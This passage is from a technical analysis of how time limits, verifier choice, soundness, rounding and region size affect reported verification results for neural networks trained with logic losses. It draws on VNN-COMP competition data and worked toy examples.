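For the invented networks, that range is −10 to 40 points, so the lead could disappear, as it does in the table, or become a small deficit.

The same uncertainty arises with real networks and much longer limits. Ladner and colleagues give results on one set of VNN-COMP queries for six image classifiers produced by certified training. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 queries per classifier. Two of the classifiers use the same data (CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs) and the same ε of 2/255, but one is wider, with more units in its layers.

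| Classifier | Verified | Undecided after 1,000 s | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The standard classifier leads by 5.8 points, but the wide one could satisfy the property on more images. Even with a time limit more than 30 times as long as in the logic studies, the results do not show whether the wide classifier is less robust or only slower to verify.

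### How timeouts can hide an improvement

The opposite error occurs when training removes many violations but leaves properties that the verifier cannot prove in time. For the Clothing/Footwear property at ε = 0.1, Flinkow and colleagues report the following means over five networks, with the falsified share obtained here by subtraction:

| Network | Verified | Undecided | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
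| Baseline | 19.0% | 1.8% | 79.2% |
| DL2 | 31.0% | 36.6% | 32.4% |
| Change | +12.0 points | +34.8 points | −46.8 points |

After DL2 training, the share of queries for which Marabou found violations fell by 46.8 percentage points, but the verified share rose by only 12.0 points. The undecided share rose by the other 34.8 points. The verified share alone therefore shows only about a quarter of the drop in falsified queries.

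Some of that change may not be an improvement, because Marabou may also take longer to find counterexamples for the DL2 networks. Based on the counts alone, DL2 increases the share of queries that truly hold by between 10.2 and 48.6 percentage points. A PGD attack using QLL's gradients failed on 61.8% of images for the DL2 networks, so the property holds on at most about 62% of them, which lowers the maximum gain to about 43 points.

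The baseline's 19.0% has a standard deviation of zero across the five networks. The property always holds for trousers and bags, which make up a fifth of Fashion-MNIST, and Marabou probably proved it only for these pictures in the baseline networks. If so, DL2's 12 extra points are a rise from zero on the pictures where the property can fail.

Halving ε reverses the effect of timeouts for the same networks. The baseline then has 54.0% of queries verified and 12.4% undecided, while DL2 has 85.6% verified and 8.8% undecided. With DL2, the verified share is 31.6 points higher and the falsified share is 28.0 points lower, so the other 3.6 points of the increase come from fewer undecided queries. No fixed correction for the time limit would suit both values of ε.

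The verifier's time limit cannot explain QLL's lead over DL2, the paper's main comparison on this property. In their introduction, Flinkow and colleagues report 97.4% verified for QLL and 31.0% for DL2. A longer limit could raise DL2's figure to at most 67.6% and could not lower QLL's, so QLL would still lead by at least 29.8 points on average.

STL and QLL both keep rewarding a wider margin after the property is satisfied, which should make proofs easier and so reduce timeouts. On strong classification robustness for MNIST, both logics leave far fewer queries undecided than DL2. On Clothing/Footwear, however, STL leaves about 35% undecided at every setting of its parameter, close to DL2's 36.6%. Rewarding a margin is evidently not enough to reduce timeouts much when the property joins several comparisons with "and".

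For the Maynooth MNIST results at ε = 0.3 and above, a longer time limit could only strengthen the case for training with a logic loss, because the baseline has no undecided queries that the verifier might still prove, while the other two networks have many.

### Time limits in the competition and in the logic studies

VNN-COMP began in 2020 as a way to compare verifiers under common conditions. In 2026 it had 13 tools and 3,618 queries, divided into 30 sets that the competition calls benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues set out the time rules:

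- Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each of its queries.
- The limits within a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, which allows six queries of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes. This cap is nominal, since two benchmarks in 2026 had totals of 11.5 and 15 hours.
- Every team chooses one of three types of rented computer that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics card, and the other two have fewer cores and a graphics card.
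- The organisers measure how long each tool takes to start, using trivially small networks, and adjust the time limits to compensate.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers had dropped the speed bonus that earlier competitions gave the year before, so a correct answer just before the time limit earns the same points as an immediate one. Like a verified share, the score now counts only what a tool settled within the limit.

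The 2026 limits vary widely:

| Benchmark | Queries | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 20 s |
| Image classifiers from three training methods (CORA) | 180 | 30 s on average |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 200 | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 200 | 100 s |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 100 s |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 186 | 116 s |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 480 s |

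Some of these limits come from dividing six hours by the number of queries: 20 seconds for each of the 1,080 sentence queries, 480 seconds for each of the 45 traffic-sign queries and, after rounding, 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries. The original verification of the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Limits set this way depend on the available computing budget, not on how long the properties take to verify.

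The 30-second limit in the Maynooth and QLL studies is less than a third of the competition's usual allowance for image classifiers. But the competition's networks are mostly much larger, and the proposers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed images that a quick method could verify. A query on one of the small QLL networks may therefore be easier to finish in 30 seconds than a competition query in 100. The limits may also cover different amounts of work. VNN-COMP's limit applies to a whole robustness property, including all the competing classes, whereas the QLL paper's applies to each "verification instance". If a property with several parts counts as several instances, one image could receive several times 30 seconds.

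A short limit can also be deliberate. The CORA benchmark uses one to encourage fast verification and to test training methods meant to make networks easier to verify. Its results are meant to reflect speed, so it is not an error that they combine the effects of fewer violations and quicker proofs. The two logic studies instead use verification to show how often a property holds.

The effect of a time limit depends on the hardware, because a faster computer checks more cases in the same time. The QLL experiments ran on a desktop machine with an Intel i9-13900KF processor, an RTX 4090 graphics card and 64 GB of memory, plus 250 GiB of disk space that could be used as much slower extra memory during verification. Anyone who repeats them on an older laptop with the same networks and the same 30-second limit should expect more timeouts.

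Comparisons over time have the same problem. The verifier PyRAT ran on the 64-core machine without a graphics card in VNN-COMP 2025 and on a machine with a graphics card in 2026. Any difference in its results between those years combines the effects of software and hardware changes.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to check simplified parts of networks, reports both its time limit and its hardware. With a limit of 45 seconds of case-splitting per query, the timeout rate was between 1% and 1.6% on three image collections, which ran on a graphics card. The rate was 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task, which ran on a two-core processor without a graphics card. The networks also differed, so the hardware may not be the cause.

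The study excludes timed-out queries from its robustness figures, but at a timeout rate of 1% this can change each figure by at most one percentage point.

Start-up time takes up a larger share of a short time limit. In 2026 the tools needed between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds to start. Without the organisers' correction, the slowest tool would use more than a third of a 30-second limit to start up, but about a tenth of a 100-second limit.

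### The cost of a longer limit

Verification takes too much computing time for a higher limit to be an obvious solution. In the QLL experiments, it took nearly nine days, 2.4 times as long as training, even with small networks and a 30-second limit.

Undecided queries take up a disproportionate share of computing time because each one uses the full time allowed. In the VNN-COMP results for certified training, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds each. These were 5% of the queries, but running them one after another would take about 35 days.

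The time verification takes also limits which networks researchers can compare. Kaulen and colleagues wanted to test many training settings for each certified-training method, but judged it computationally infeasible to run complete verification on every resulting network. They used a fast, incomplete verifier to search for good settings and ran complete verification only for the final results. This is sensible, but it can favour settings whose networks are easy to verify, because the fast verifier proves a property only when rough bounds are enough.

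### Reporting more than one time limit

If researchers record how long each query takes to solve, they can show the effect of the time limit without running the verifier again. Sorting the times from shortest to longest gives a curve of the number of queries solved against the time allowed, often called a cactus plot. VNN-COMP publishes one for each benchmark. If network B's curve rises early and then flattens while network A's is still climbing at 30 seconds, B's lead at that point is probably due partly to its queries being solved faster. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the time limit.

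For networks trained with a logic loss, a plot of solved queries against the time limit needs separate curves for proofs and counterexamples. With a single curve, a network with 90 quick counterexamples looks the same as one with 90 quick proofs.

A verifier can also find counterexamples and proofs at different speeds. SuperSimple, a basic tool in VNN-COMP 2026, runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds, without splitting the query into cases. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but none of α,β-CROWN's 127 proofs. The benchmark's proposers had removed the easiest proofs in advance, which exaggerates the contrast. On the unfiltered CORA benchmark, SuperSimple found 126 of 127 counterexamples and 21 of 25 proofs. If a verifier starts with an attack, F(T) may therefore level off early while V(T) continues to rise. The QLL results show that this pattern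 need not hold for Marabou, since PGD found many violations that Marabou had missed.

A cactus plot stops at the time limit, so it cannot show whether verifiers would solve more queries with more time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gave verifiers 900 seconds per query and found correct answers spread fairly evenly across the whole period. A 30-second limit would have missed many of these answers, and the results up to that point would not have shown how many.

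The second remedy is to rerun only the undecided queries with a longer limit. Because the settled queries keep their answers, this gives the same result as rerunning the whole set and takes much less time. For every 100 Clothing/Footwear queries, a rerun at 300 seconds would take at most about three hours for an average DL2 network and nine minutes for an average baseline network. A study without time to rerun every undecided query could rerun a random sample and use it to estimate how many of the undecided queries hold.

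Rerunning the verifier with a longer time limit can bias the comparison if researchers give the extra time only to their preferred method, or keep raising the limit until that method leads. Researchers should choose the longer limit before they see the new results and apply it to every network in the comparison, including the baseline.

More time also does not help with every undecided query. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, more than half of the inconclusive results came close to the 900-second limit, but almost a third came in the first few seconds. The paper attributes these early results to verifiers that in effect reject a problem without trying to solve it. Results labelled "unknown" should therefore be split into timeouts and queries that the verifier could not handle.

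Some studies report average solving time. *SART* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up complete verification, reports the mean verification time in seconds alongside outcomes of safe, unsafe or timeout. Its CPU and GPU experiments ran on different machines, so part of any difference in time between them comes from the hardware. Averaging only solved queries can also mislead, because the average falls when a slow query times out and is excluded.

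Penalised mean runtime avoids that defect by charging each undecided query more than the time limit. The usual version, PAR-2, charges twice the limit:

PAR-2 = (total time of decided queries + 2T · U) / N

Suppose T is 30 seconds, every decided query takes 5 seconds, and the verifier leaves 40 of 100 queries undecided for network A and 10 of 100 for network B. A then has a PAR-2 of 27 seconds, and B has a PAR-2 of 10.5 seconds. These scores correctly show that B is quicker to verify, but they don't measure how often each network satisfies the property.

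PAR-2 can be a badly misleading measure of a trained network, because a quick counterexample improves it as much as a quick proof. With the same assumed 5 seconds per decided query, the Clothing/Footwear baseline would have a PAR-2 of about 6 seconds and DL2 about 25. The baseline would look four times better, mainly because Marabou quickly refuted the property on 79.2% of its queries. Averaging only over properties that hold would remove this distortion, but nobody knows which of the undecided properties hold.

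## How does the choice of verifier affect the result?

Two verifiers can produce very different verified shares with the same networks, queries and time limits. VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 queries about image classifiers produced by certified training. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 27 of them (45%), PyRAT six (10%) and SuperSimple none. Verifiers reason about a region in different ways, which a network with two neurons can illustrate.

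### Soundness and completeness in a two-neuron network

Consider a network with one input x, which ranges from −1 to 1, two ReLU units and one output:

score = 2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The property requires a score of at least 0.7 for every x in the region. It holds because at most one of the two units is on for any x, and together they subtract the absolute value of x. This is never more than 1, so the lowest score is 1.

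Interval bounds cannot prove this. They put the output of each unit between 0 and 1, so the score could be as low as 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is below 0.7. A score of 0 is actually impossible, because both units would have to output 1, which requires x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. But interval bounds treat each unit separately and ignore that both outputs depend on the same x. The verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the query is undecided.

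Splitting the whole region into two cases, according to whether the first unit is on or off, gives a proof. If the first unit is on, x lies between 0 and 1. The second unit then outputs 0, so the score is at least 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. If the first unit is off, x lies between −1 and 0. The second unit then outputs at most 1, so the score is again at least 1.

The interval method is sound because the true score never falls below the bound it computes, but it is incomplete because that bound stays at 0 however long the verifier runs. Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, so the network has a finite number of on-off combinations, and it is linear within each one. A verifier that can split on every unit and solve each linear case exactly is therefore complete.

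### How the verifiers work

Marabou turns a query into a set of constraints and looks for values that satisfy them all. For the small network, it would look for an x between −1 and 1 with a score below 0.7. Each ReLU unit adds a constraint with two cases. With the first unit on, the score is 2 − x, which is below 0.7 only if x is above 1.3, outside the region. The other case fails in the same way, so there is no counterexample. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Marabou also computes bounds and uses a specialised form of convex optimisation. Marabou can divide a query into parts and solve them in parallel.

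α,β-CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU unit between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. These two upper lines add up to exactly 1 for every x, so the score is at least 1, and the verifier has a proof without splitting. Unlike intervals, the lines record how each unit depends on x, which lets the dependencies cancel out.

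The verifier has some freedom in choosing the lines, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. If the bound is still too loose, the tool uses branch and bound, which splits units into cases and uses the information from each split to tighten the bounds again. A graphics card can compute the bounds for many cases at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the query to a mixed integer programming solver.

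SuperSimple also uses adjustable linear bounds but stops before the branching stage, so it is incomplete.

### What "unknown" means from a complete verifier

In the QLL paper, Flinkow and colleagues describe formal verification as sound and complete, but the time limit left 30.0% of the queries for QLL on MNIST classification robustness undecided.

An incomplete verifier returns "unknown" because its bounds are too loose, while a complete one usually does so because it ran out of time. This difference mainly affects what to do next, since more time may settle the query for a complete verifier but cannot help an incomplete one that has already finished. Using a complete verifier therefore does not justify counting undecided queries as violations or leaving them out.

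Knowing which tool a study used is not always enough to determine whether a run was complete, or even sound. Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition includes descriptions of the tools by their developers. PyRAT's developers describe it as complete for ReLU-based networks. NNV has several exact and approximate methods, and one for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A study that uses a tool with several methods needs to state which one it ran.

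### Why the logic studies use Marabou

Flinkow and colleagues chose Marabou because it accepts a more general class of properties than some other verifiers. Users can define any linear property of a network's inputs and outputs. The competition's original file format, VNN-LIB 1.0, is more restrictive. For example, it cannot express a property that compares the same network's outputs on two inputs.

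The properties in the QLL experiments do not appear to need this generality. A counterexample to classification robustness is an image where another class scores higher than the true one. For Exactly-One, it is an image where the network predicts both faces of some opposite pair, or neither. The competition's format could already express both kinds of counterexample as a list of alternatives, each a set of simple conditions on the outputs.

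Marabou's advantage has also narrowed. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version of the format, VNN-LIB 2.0, which supports multiple networks and repeated uses of the same network. Four of the 2026 benchmarks existed only in the new format, and the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with a correct answer on all 200 queries in those benchmarks. The competition took place in July, two months after the QLL paper appeared, so the team could not have considered this result when choosing its verifier. Marabou also has a practical advantage for such work because Vehicle already translates properties into Marabou queries.

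The cost may be fewer proofs within the time limit. Marabou is not among the 13 tools of 2026 or the seven listed for 2025. Brix and colleagues give its results beside those of α,β-CROWN in 2024, when it came third of eight:

| VNN-COMP 2024, regular track | α,β-CROWN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | With a graphics card | 64 virtual cores, no graphics card |
| Score | 1,200.0 | 751.0 |
| Proofs | 1,292 | 690 |
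| Counterexamples | 993 | 704 |

α,β-CROWN produced 1.9 times as many proofs and 1.4 times as many counterexamples. These totals cover many kinds of network, some far larger than those in the logic studies, so the ratio need not be the same for a small MNIST classifier. Hardware also contributes to the difference. The competition report lists Marabou as a program for ordinary processors, so the graphics card in the computer used for the QLL experiments probably did little to speed up verification.

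QLL's average lead over DL2 on MNIST classification robustness holds however undecided queries are counted, so a faster sound verifier that decided more queries without changing Marabou's answers could not overturn it. On Exactly-One for dice, the intervals for QLL and STL overlap, so a second verifier could determine which logic does better.

### Can a verifier favour one training method?

A verifier can favour networks whose bounds happen to be tight. The three small networks below have the same input region as before, and the property again requires a score of at least 0.7. Each network's lowest score is exactly 1, so all three satisfy the property by the same margin.

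| Network | Lowest score | Interval bound | Linear bound | Bound after one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 1.2 − 0.2 · ReLU(x) − 0.2 · ReLU(−x) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| C: 1 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Interval bounds prove the property only for B, whose weights are small enough that treating the units separately does no harm. Linear bounds prove it for A and B but not for C, where they must combine a line below the first unit with a line above the second, and even the best choice of lines gives a bound of 0.5. One split proves the property for C, because the output is then 1 + x when x is positive and 1 otherwise. If the three networks came from three logic losses, a study using only interval bounds would rank B's loss first, although the networks are equally robust.

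Similar reversals occur with real networks. MalBeWare is a VNN-COMP benchmark of malware classifiers, and NN4Sys consists of networks for tasks inside computer systems, such as looking up records in a database. In the 2026 results, SuperSimple proved 80% of the MalBeWare queries but only 13% of the NN4Sys queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 81% and 100%. A ranking by verified share can therefore depend on the verifier. This comparison does not measure a bias towards a training method, because the benchmarks differ in their tasks, architectures and properties as well as their training.

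Logic losses could create such a bias without being designed to. In network A, the interval bound is 1 below the true lowest score. If training raised that score from 1 to 1.7, the bound would rise to 0.7 and the interval method would prove the property. A verifier with loose bounds should therefore prove the property more often for networks trained with STL and QLL, which reward such a margin, than for those trained with DL2. A complete verifier with unlimited time would remove this advantage, but part of it can remain under a 30-second limit.

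Flinkow and colleagues use only Marabou for verification, so we cannot tell from their results how much of QLL's lead depends on the verifier. Running a second verifier on the same queries would test this directly. Researchers could also combine the two sets of results. For example, if one verifier proves six of ten queries and another proves five, including two that the first left undecided, then eight queries are proved, provided both verifiers are sound. To keep the comparison fair, researchers would have to run both verifiers on every network, including the baseline.

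The choice of queries can also favour a verifier. The benchmark of certified-training classifiers has ten queries per classifier, chosen by how long α,β-CROWN took to solve them, and α,β-CROWN had already solved seven of each ten within 1,000 seconds. Its lead over PyRAT, 27 proofs to six, therefore partly reflects how the queries were chosen.

### How much does a simple verifier prove?

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple in the competition partly to find out how many queries need an advanced verifier. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples in the regular track, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced 544 proofs, 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Its share of proofs would be higher if some benchmarks had not excluded easy images.

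The difference between simple and advanced tools varies greatly from one benchmark to another:

| Benchmark | Queries | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by PyRAT | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers (MalBeWare) | 150 | 121 | 118 | 120 |
| Image classifiers from three training methods (CORA) | 180 | 25 | 24 | 21 |
| Sheared MNIST digits | 72 | 64 | 64 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 186 | 139 | 139 | 54 |
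| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 418 | 387 | 161 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 194 | 194 | 163 | 26 |
| Certified-training classifiers | 60 | 27 | 6 | 0 |

The choice among these three tools changes the verified share by at most two percentage points for the malware classifiers, but by 87 points for the computer-systems networks. Researchers who compare logic losses could run a simple tool first to learn how much the choice affects their own results. If linear bounds alone prove nearly every query that Marabou proves, the choice of verifier probably matters little.

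Such a run would also help separate robustness from ease of verification. If Marabou produces a similar number of proofs for two networks, but bounds alone prove far more for one of them, that network is easier to verify.

SuperSimple is a limited check on robustness because it relies on PGD to find counterexamples. VNN-COMP 2026 included SoundnessBench, a set of 60 artificial queries, some of which have hidden counterexamples that PGD tends to miss. α,β-CROWN received credit for 45 counterexamples, and SuperSimple received credit for none.

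### False proofs

All the calculations so far assume that the verifier's proofs are correct. But verifiers can have bugs, and some report results that their method cannot guarantee. For example, the first small network's score is 1.5, 2 and 1.5 at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5. A verifier that sampled only these points and took 1.5 as the lowest score would report a proof that the score is always at least 1.2, but the score is 1 when x = 1.

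The VNN-COMP entry SobolBox works roughly like this, although it searches much more thoroughly for the lowest and highest outputs. Its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound", but it received credit for 204 of them in 2026. Other tools proved similar numbers of properties on the same benchmarks, so most of the properties SobolBox reported as proved are probably true. But an engineer who needs a guarantee cannot use these proofs, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

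VNN-COMP discourages wrong answers with a penalty. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided query earns none, and an incorrect answer costs 150 points. A tool that is right with probability p therefore expects to earn

10p − 150(1 − p)

points per answer. This is positive only if p is above 93.75%, so even an unsound tool gains points if it is right often enough.

The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. They can identify a false proof if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same property. If nobody finds one, they count the proof as correct. On a benchmark of vision transformers (a type of image classifier), ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had excluded most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may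 therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's 200 proofs may be correct, but the absence of penalties is weak evidence that they are.

In 2024, Marabou had a soundness problem with networks that use softmax and bilinear operations, which multiply computed values together. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou passed part of the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that the constraints had no solution even where counterexamples were expected. Marabou treats "no solution" as proof of the property, so such an error produces a false proof. The developers of α,β-CROWN helped discover the fault. The networks in the QLL experiments use ReLU units, so this fault gives no specific reason to doubt their results.

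Benchmarks with known answers provide a stronger test. One, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logic puzzles as neural networks, half of which have a solution. A counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, answered all 100 queries correctly. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore scoring future competitions against known answers.

They list the following numbers of incorrect results in the regular track:

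| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

A tool also incurs a penalty if it correctly reports a violation but supplies an invalid counterexample, so these figures are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes much of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Marabou's 2024 total of 403 is not a count of false proofs either, because it combines incorrect results with missing counterexamples.

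A tool's absence from the list does not prove that it is sound. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second in 2026 with no incorrect results recorded in 3,108 answers. But a false proof would have gone unnoticed if no other tool had found a counterexample.

Studies of logic losses have even less protection against false proofs, because they usually run one verifier and have no other results to contradict it. One check that takes little compute is to attack every query the verifier reports as proved, since a single valid counterexample shows that a proof is false. In the main results of the QLL paper, average constraint security is never lower than the average verified share, as expected if the proofs are correct. This comparison is only a rough check, because the averages cover different sets of images and could hide a contradiction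 on a single image.

A better safeguard is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition.

### Numerical error

Even a correct proof may fail to describe the program that people run, because the program rounds its results and many verifiers ignore the rounding. Consider a network with one ReLU unit:

score = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

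For x between 0.7 and 1, the score equals x in exact arithmetic, so the property that the score is at least 0.7 holds. In the common 32-bit number format, neighbouring values near 100 million are 8 apart, so the program rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000. It then returns a score of 0 for every x in the range, which violates the property.

Ordinary training does not produce numbers this extreme, and rounding normally changes a score only slightly. The change matters when the lowest score in a region is very close to the threshold. This may happen more often in networks trained with DL2 than in those trained with QLL or STL, because DL2 does not reward a margin. Rounding probably affects few queries, but the number can't be determined from the published percentages.

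Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could change the problem, because an input just outside the region might count as a violation inside it. In network A, for example, the score is at least 1 throughout the region but is 0.99999 at x = 1.00001, just outside it. One tool could correctly prove the bound while another received credit for that input as a counterexample.

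The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of the software and place the result in one of three classes:

- The counterexample is correct if the input lies within the region and the output violates the property exactly.
- It is correct with tolerance if the input lies within the region but the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴.
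- Otherwise it is incorrect and costs 150 points.

A counterexample in the middle class earns the full 10 points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that proved the property. Two tools can therefore earn points for opposite answers to the same query. This seems to have happened on a benchmark of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, where α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, with no penalties for either. These add up to 51, so at least one query counts as proved for one tool and refuted for the other, probably because of the tolerance rule.

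Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise. It makes the check repeatable, but the reference software also rounds its results, so a different version of that software could classify a borderline counterexample differently.

Some verifiers account for rounding when they compute bounds. PyRAT's developers state that it does so on a CPU. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, so some of its results may not account for rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* examines another approach, which is to verify the program with its rounded arithmetic instead of the mathematical network.

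## How do the size of the region and the strictness of the property affect the result?

The percentage of queries verified for a given network depends on the region and the property, even with a perfect verifier and unlimited time. In the QLL experiments, Marabou verified strong classification robustness for the baseline MNIST networks on 66.6% of queries when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, and on 2.0% when the limit was 0.1.

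### Why the share falls as ε grows

All pictures within 0.05 of a given picture of a 7 lie inside the larger cube of pictures within 0.1 of it. A property proved for the larger cube therefore also holds in the smaller one, and a counterexample in the smaller cube is also a counterexample in the larger one.

Each picture x̂ on which the network meets the property thus has a robustness radius r(x̂), the largest ε for which the property still holds. With exact answers, the share of pictures that satisfy the property at ε is

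S(ε) = (1/N) Σ [r(x̂) ≥ ε]

where a picture that fails without any change never counts. As ε grows, pictures drop out of this sum and none return, so S(ε) can only fall. A measured verified share can depart from this rule because of timeouts, which tend to cluster near the radius. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports many timeouts in the range of ε where answers turn from proofs to counterexamples.

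Classification robustness requires the true class to score highest throughout the region. At ε = 0, the region contains only the original picture, so this property is the same as ordinary accuracy, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out. The MNIST networks that Flinkow and colleagues trained for this property have average accuracies between 96.1% and 97.7%, so their curves start close together.

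The curves also end close together. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) observes that every input has some perturbation size beyond which counterexamples exist. On MNIST, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a uniformly mid-grey picture is within 0.5 of every other picture. A network gives that grey picture one label, so at ε = 0.5 classification robustness can hold only for pictures of one digit, about a tenth of the total (ignoring exact ties).

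Two training methods can therefore look alike at a very small or very large ε even if one is much better in between.

### How a lead changes with ε

For strong classification robustness on MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues report these results at half the training ε and at the full value:

| Network | Verified at ε = 0.05 | Verified at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.6% | 2.0% |
| DL2 | 95.6% | 24.2% |
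| QLL | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| QLL's lead over DL2 | 4.4 points | 69.2 points |

At ε = 0.05, DL2's success rate is so close to 100% that no method could lead it by more than 4.4 points. Doubling ε to 0.1 lowers DL2's rate by 71.4 points and QLL's by only 6.6. Timeouts do not account for the change, since QLL would lead by at least 40.0 points at ε = 0.1 however the undecided queries turned out.

On classification robustness, by contrast, QLL's lead over DL2 shrinks from 49.6 points at ε = 0.1 (88.2% against 38.6%) to 35.6 points at ε = 0.2 (46.0% against 10.4%), because QLL's share falls by 42.2 points and DL2's by only 28.2.

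The 2026 slides by Flinkow and Monahan report dice results at three region sizes for the Not-Both property, which forbids predicting two opposite faces together.

| Network | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 51.5% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| The team's new logic | 100.0% | 100.0% | 91.2% |
| DL2's lead over the baseline | 30.9 points | 16.2 points | 1.5 points |

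As the region grows from ε = 4/255 to 16/255, DL2's lead over the baseline shrinks from 21 of the 68 test pictures to 11 and then to one. DL2 more than doubles the number of proofs at 4/255, but a reader who saw only the results at 16/255 would conclude that it had achieved almost nothing. Over the same range, the new logic's lead over DL2 grows from 48.5 to 89.7 percentage points.

In the Maynooth MNIST results, DL2's lead over the baseline in verified share rises and then falls as ε grows. The lead is 60.0 points at ε = 0.1, 76.2 at 0.2, 36.6 at 0.3, 23.4 at 0.35 and 14.6 at 0.4.

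The ranking of two logics can also reverse as the region grows. On the same dice property in the QLL paper, with each logic's parameter set to 1, QLL leads STL by 91.8% to 90.6% at ε = 2/255, but STL leads QLL by 82.4% to 77.9% at ε = 4/255. Undecided queries are too few to explain the reversal, but both gaps are small compared with the variation across seeds.

### Training, attack and verification can use different values of ε

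The QLL paper's main results use the same ε for training, attack and verification. Most of the Maynooth queries instead cover smaller regions than those used in training, where ε was 0.4.

It is risky to compare two studies just because they report the same ε. The Maynooth study and the QLL paper both verified DL2 networks for strong classification robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.1, using Marabou with a 30-second limit. The verified share was 99.0% in the Maynooth study and 24.2% in the QLL paper. Training at four times the ε probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the baselines were trained without ε and also differ (39.0% against 2.0%). The networks differ too, and their pixels or scores may be on different scales.

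*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) tests several training values of ε against several verification values, on networks whose weights and activations each take only two values. At a fixed verification ε, networks trained with a larger ε took less time to verify, and the gap between accuracy under a PGD attack and verified accuracy narrowed. At the smallest verification ε, training with a larger ε raised verified accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack. The true share of inputs classified robustly lies between these two accuracies, so it may not have risen. Some of the benefit of a large training ε can come from networks being easier to verify rather than more robust.

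Reports also need to state the attack's ε. Flinkow and Monahan's slides report constraint security without giving an ε, but it must have been larger than 4/255 if the attack and the verifier used the same networks and pictures. For DL2, the attack failed on 29.4% of the pictures (20 of 68), so it found violations on the other 48. The verifier proved the property on 35 pictures at ε = 4/255. If the attack had searched the same region or a smaller one, at least 15 pictures would have had both a proof and a counterexample, which is impossible.

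The slides do not give the training ε either. The group's 2025 dice poster used 16/255, which would fit. Training on a larger region could also help to explain why the new logic reaches 100% at 4/255 in the slides, while QLL reaches at most 82.9% at the same ε in the paper, which also used 4/255 for training.

### What one unit of ε means

An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. If a program rescales this range to run from 0 to 1, ε = 4/255 allows a change of four steps and ε = 0.1 allows 25.5.

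Many programs then normalise the data by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST. If ε = 0.1 applies after this division, a pixel's brightness can change by only about 0.031, or eight steps. The region is then less than a third as wide as it would be if the same ε applied before normalisation. If images are normalised, the paper needs to state whether ε applies before or after.

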